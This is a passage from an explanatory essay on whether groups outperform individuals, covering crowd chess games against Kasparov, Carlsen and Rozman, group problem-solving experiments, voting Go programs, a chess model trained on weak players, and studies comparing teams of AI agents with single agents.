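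The model also shows how one person can match thousands. Someone whose *average* idea was worth 174 would do as well as the best of 5,000 ordinary people, and a crowd ten times as large would be ahead by only 11 points.

Miles thought even this overestimated corporations, for two reasons. One is that people's ideas are not independent. If every pair of people has a correlation of *ρ*, the gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of one half, a thousand people reach only 146, which fewer than 60 independent people could match. The World Team was even worse off, because nearly all its voters saw the same few recommendations.

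The other is that somebody has to recognise the best idea. If the group's ratings of ideas have a correlation of *r* with their true quality, the gain is multiplied by *r*, so mediocre judges with *r* = 0.5 would cut the thousand-person result from 165 to 132. Miles's example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which an expert commentator at first took for a mistake. Miles argued that if an employee had proposed the move, the managers would have turned it down.

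The World Team lost because it failed to recognize drawing moves that had already been proposed. On move 54, three of its four advisers suggested moves that would have drawn the game, so more suggestions would not have helped.

In other ways the model underrates groups. In the model, people never improve on each other's ideas, whereas several people worked on 26...f4 before Krush recommended it. Groups can also be better judges than their members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which individuals and groups of four attempted the same puzzles. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Miles also says that a group will never have an idea that no human could have. That may well be true, but it does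 not follow from the model, because a bell curve has no upper limit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and AISafety.info applies them to corporations. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster. A corporation can't write an operating system in a minute, or play great chess at a second per move, however many people it employs. A quality superintelligence has better thoughts. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's general relativity. Corporations come closest to a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller minds, although Bostrom reserves the term for something far more capable than any existing group. The World Team took a day over each move, and its most original move, 10...Qe6, was Krush's own idea.

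Miles makes a similar point about speed, distinguishing how much work a system does from how quickly it reacts. A thousand people can add up a long list of numbers quickly by taking a piece each, but they cannot speed up a simulation in which each step depends on the one before. Corporations do enormous amounts of work but react slowly, and he thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them. A superintelligent program might both get through work quickly and react quickly.

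A commenter on the AI Impacts article proposed a stricter test of superintelligence, which is whether people should assume that its surprising choices are good. A strong chess player with hours to think should assume this about a modern engine's moves, because the player has no realistic chance of finding better ones. Nobody trusts a corporation that much, and outsiders often see a company's mistake years before the company corrects it, so by this standard corporations are not superintelligences. Someone replied that the test is relative, and that an institution might pass it against some people and not others. The World Team failed it against its own members on move 58, when the voters chose a move that the forum had already refuted.

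## Later crowd games and experiments with groups

By the end of 2025 the website Chess.com had staged three games modelled on Kasparov's. The crowd lost two of them and drew one.

In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat 68,969 players and their four coaches in only 24 moves. The crowd found a good new move in the opening, as the World Team had in 1999, but this time its position collapsed soon afterwards. Green, in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, thought it must have helped Anand to have Kasparov's experience to learn from.

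Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, drew a match against more than 143,000 people in April and May 2025. Chess.com had predicted in *Announcing*, its notice of the match, that he would win "by a wide margin".

### The draw with Carlsen

The crowd played Black and chose each move by a 24-hour plurality vote. Five coaches, one of them a grandmaster, posted advice below the board. The game was Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a semi-random order, so memorised openings are of little use. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, counted 508,000 votes and more than 30,000 comments. Over 32 moves, that comes to about 16,000 votes per move, or one participant in nine, close to the usual turnout in 1999.

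The crowd nearly blundered on move five, when 35% voted for 5...Bc5, a bishop move that loses a piece. The knight exchange 5...Nxd4 won by 700 votes, so about 350 people could have reversed the result by switching their votes.

Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, wrote as Fischwitsch in *Magnus Vs. The World Update* about a long struggle over the pawn move ...c5. It attacked Carlsen's queen for one move, but the coaches thought it would damage Black's pawns for the rest of the game. On move eight it led the early voting until a campaign of analysis and memes put a bishop move ahead by just over 600 votes. On move 12 the same kind of campaign failed, and 12...c5 got more votes than the next two most popular moves combined.

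The coaches were in despair. Carlsen was pleased at first, but later decided the move was good, because he had missed a follow-up that made the position equal. The voters overruled their advisers and may well have been right, although many of them probably just wanted to attack the queen. After that, the regulars agreed on replies in advance and voted for them early, hoping the lead would attract other voters. Carlsen said the crowd never gave him a chance from then on.

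The draw was a better result than the World Team's, but it is only slightly better evidence that many minds combine well. The World Team also had a drawn position for 53 moves, and this game lasted only 32. Carlsen said the crowd had avoided the most enterprising moves, and when voters debated whether to play on for a win, most preferred to draw by repeating moves, according to Xataka On's *Magnus Carlsen Is the Greatest Chess Player in History*. Players who want only a draw can greatly improve their chances by trading pieces and avoiding mistakes. Carlsen also drew with the readers of a Norwegian newspaper in 2002, when he was 11, so a draw with a crowd is weak evidence of either side's strength.

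Carlsen may not have given the game his full attention either, since he won two tournaments during its opening moves. Kasparov put a huge effort into his own game against the World, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025).

It is also hard to know how much computers helped. In 1999 both sides used engines openly. By 2025 anyone could run a free engine that was far stronger than Carlsen. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* forbids engines and tablebases during play, and the blog post *Chess.com for Tigers* quotes older site terms that allowed only databases of opening moves in vote games. Chess.com says it can detect engine users, but that is presumably much harder when somebody runs an engine at home and argues for its move in the comments. The votes on moves 5 and 12 suggest that most people were not following an engine, but a few persuasive commenters with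 engines would have been enough to influence the vote.

### A bigger crowd loses to a weaker player

A chess instructor who took part in the Carlsen game said in Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* that crowds might soon start beating the single player. But the crowd lost the next game, played between September and November 2025. Levy Rozman, a popular chess YouTuber and an International Master far weaker than Carlsen, checkmated a crowd of 225,054 in 41 moves.

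The voting rules were the same, but this game was ordinary chess, the crowd had White, and it had only two coaches, neither of them a grandmaster. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that the voters ignored the coaches on move 17 and pushed a pawn that gave Rozman's knight an excellent square. The coaches' choice on the next move, the inventive pawn move 18.h4, won by 17 votes, but three moves later the crowd fell into a trap. Mattson, who coached this crowd too, complained that the discussion had not influenced the voters.

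Unlike the World Team, which lost by following its best adviser, this crowd lost partly because it did not follow its advisers. With only one game of each kind, nobody can tell how much the coaches, the format or luck mattered. But this crowd was more than 50% larger than the one that played Carlsen, and it faced a much weaker opponent, so the number of voters cannot have mattered very much.

### People solving puzzles together

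None of these games had a control group, but experiments with simpler problems have. In 2006 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave people a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, and guessed at the code. If A + B gives DG, for example, then D must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17.

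Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone, according to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*. This baseline is demanding because the experimenters picked the best individual after seeing the results, which amounts to best-of-*n* selection by a perfect judge. A group that just followed its best member could not have beaten this baseline, so the members must have improved on each other's reasoning.

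The gains stopped early, however. The British Psychological Society reported that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

Groups did less well in an earlier experiment on working out a hidden rule. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups were as good as the best individual at avoiding implausible hypotheses, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct rule.

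A likely reason for the difference is that anyone can check arithmetic, whereas several rules may fit the same examples, so a person who has the right rule cannot prove it to the others. Chess has both kinds of problem. The analysts in 1999 could show each other that a line lost by force, but on move 54 nobody could prove that 54...Qd3 drew.

### When programs vote

Researchers can repeat a game a thousand times when programs play it. In *Multi-agent Team Formation*, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe (2013) had teams of Go programs vote on every move on a small board, always against Fuego, the strongest of the programs. One team combined Fuego with weaker programs. Another consisted of copies of Fuego, which searched slightly differently because each started from different random numbers.

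With six members, the mixed team did about 7% better than the six copies. It also beat the results of a single Fuego spread over several processors. The lead over the copies was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed a database of opening moves, so this is not very strong evidence. But it is surprising that weaker members could help at all, and the paper has a simple example of how they might. Five imaginary programs face four positions:

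| Program | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong | 50% |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Majority | right | right | right | right | 100% |

A thousand copies of program 1 would still get position 2 wrong, while the mixed team gets every position right because its members fail in different ones. Marcolino and colleagues proved that a mixed team can beat copies of the best program only if some other member is better than that program in at least one position. In their tests, each of the weaker Go programs seemed to find the best move more often than Fuego in 17% to 26% of positions, though the difference was statistically reliable in only 6% to 12%.

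Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues (2014) followed up with *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, which presented a model in which copies of one program keep making mistakes however many of them vote, while a sufficiently diverse team approaches perfect play as it grows. This is a more hopeful version of Condorcet's theorem, but it depends on finding more and more programs that make different mistakes.

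A single program can also combine the choices of many players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models to predict the next move in online games by weak players. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on those rated up to 1300, and a third on those rated up to 1500. They then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against a chess engine.

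A network that imitates its players exactly, including their blunders, can be no better than the best of them. The improvement came from lowering the "temperature", a setting for how much the network randomises between moves. Suppose 40% of players would find the right move in a position, and 15% would make each of four different mistakes. At the normal setting, the network plays the right move 40% of the time, but at a very low temperature it always plays the most common move, which is the right one. This is effectively a plurality vote of the players in the training data.

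The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500. The network that learned from players rated 1000 or less would therefore be expected to score more than 90% against the best of those players. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where a weak player might have ruined the game with one blunder.

The third network did not improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. As players get better, their choices become more alike, and voting cannot remove a mistake they all share. They also warn that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Strong chess engines do find such moves, but they do it by searching and by learning from their own games, not by averaging human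 play.

### Teams of AI agents

Since about 2023, researchers have built many teams of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, uses tools and reacts to the results. A team often beats a single agent, but it usually does more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In others, they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The single agent had the same tools and instructions as a team, and as many turns as the whole team combined.

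| Task | One agent's score | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best team scored 63% on financial analysis. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

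Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can combine the findings. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the last. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team used one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did useful work.

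Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams stop helping once one agent can do about 45% of a task alone, but this is only a rough guide. One agent did 63% of the office tasks, and the best team still did slightly better. Command-line work and financial analysis were about equally hard for one agent, but teams had very different results on them. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones can do much more alone.

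Teams also used more computation than single agents, even with equal turns. By the paper's count, they used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore have come from the extra computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of tokens to think with. The questions required several facts in sequence, each needed to find the next. At every budget above 100 tokens, the smallest tested, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best of five team designs. At 500 tokens it averaged 39%, against 38% for debate, the best team design. At 100 tokens debate led 37% to 29%, but no system had room for useful reasoning.

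Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C* and passes on. Then

$$I(Y;C)\ \ge\ I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out something important, but it cannot contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's complaint that people can only combine their thinking by talking.

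The theorem assumes that the single agent uses all its information perfectly. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered material, so a team that divides and filters the material may do better. The theorem also assumes that one agent has all the information. Nobody did in 1999, because Khalifman, Regan and the forum's other analysts had each looked at different lines.

### Does talking help?

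A single model can also answer a question several times and take a vote among its answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of AI teams. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one quick answer from a single model, and a result for repeated answers was also available. The team's advantage disappeared against the repeated answers in 53 of those comparisons.

In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A plain vote on five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, while a debate between the five was right 71.5% of the time. The improvement came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it.

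Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the agents are right. In each round, discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability *a* and talks a right agent out of its answer with probability *b*. The share of right agents then changes by

$$\Delta p=(1-p)\,a-p\,b$$

which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, it lowers accuracy in any group that starts above 75%. A group that starts at 80% falls to 78% after one round, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its mind as a right one. In reality these probabilities would also depend on how many agents already agree, which the model ignores.

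Discussion should be most useful when each agent knows something the others don't. In an extreme case, three agents each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Any two of them can only guess, even if they share their digits, but all three together can work out the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested one openly available model on problems that similarly split the evidence between agents. The debaters did better than agents who answered separately on a smaller budget, but still did worse than random guessing among the four options.
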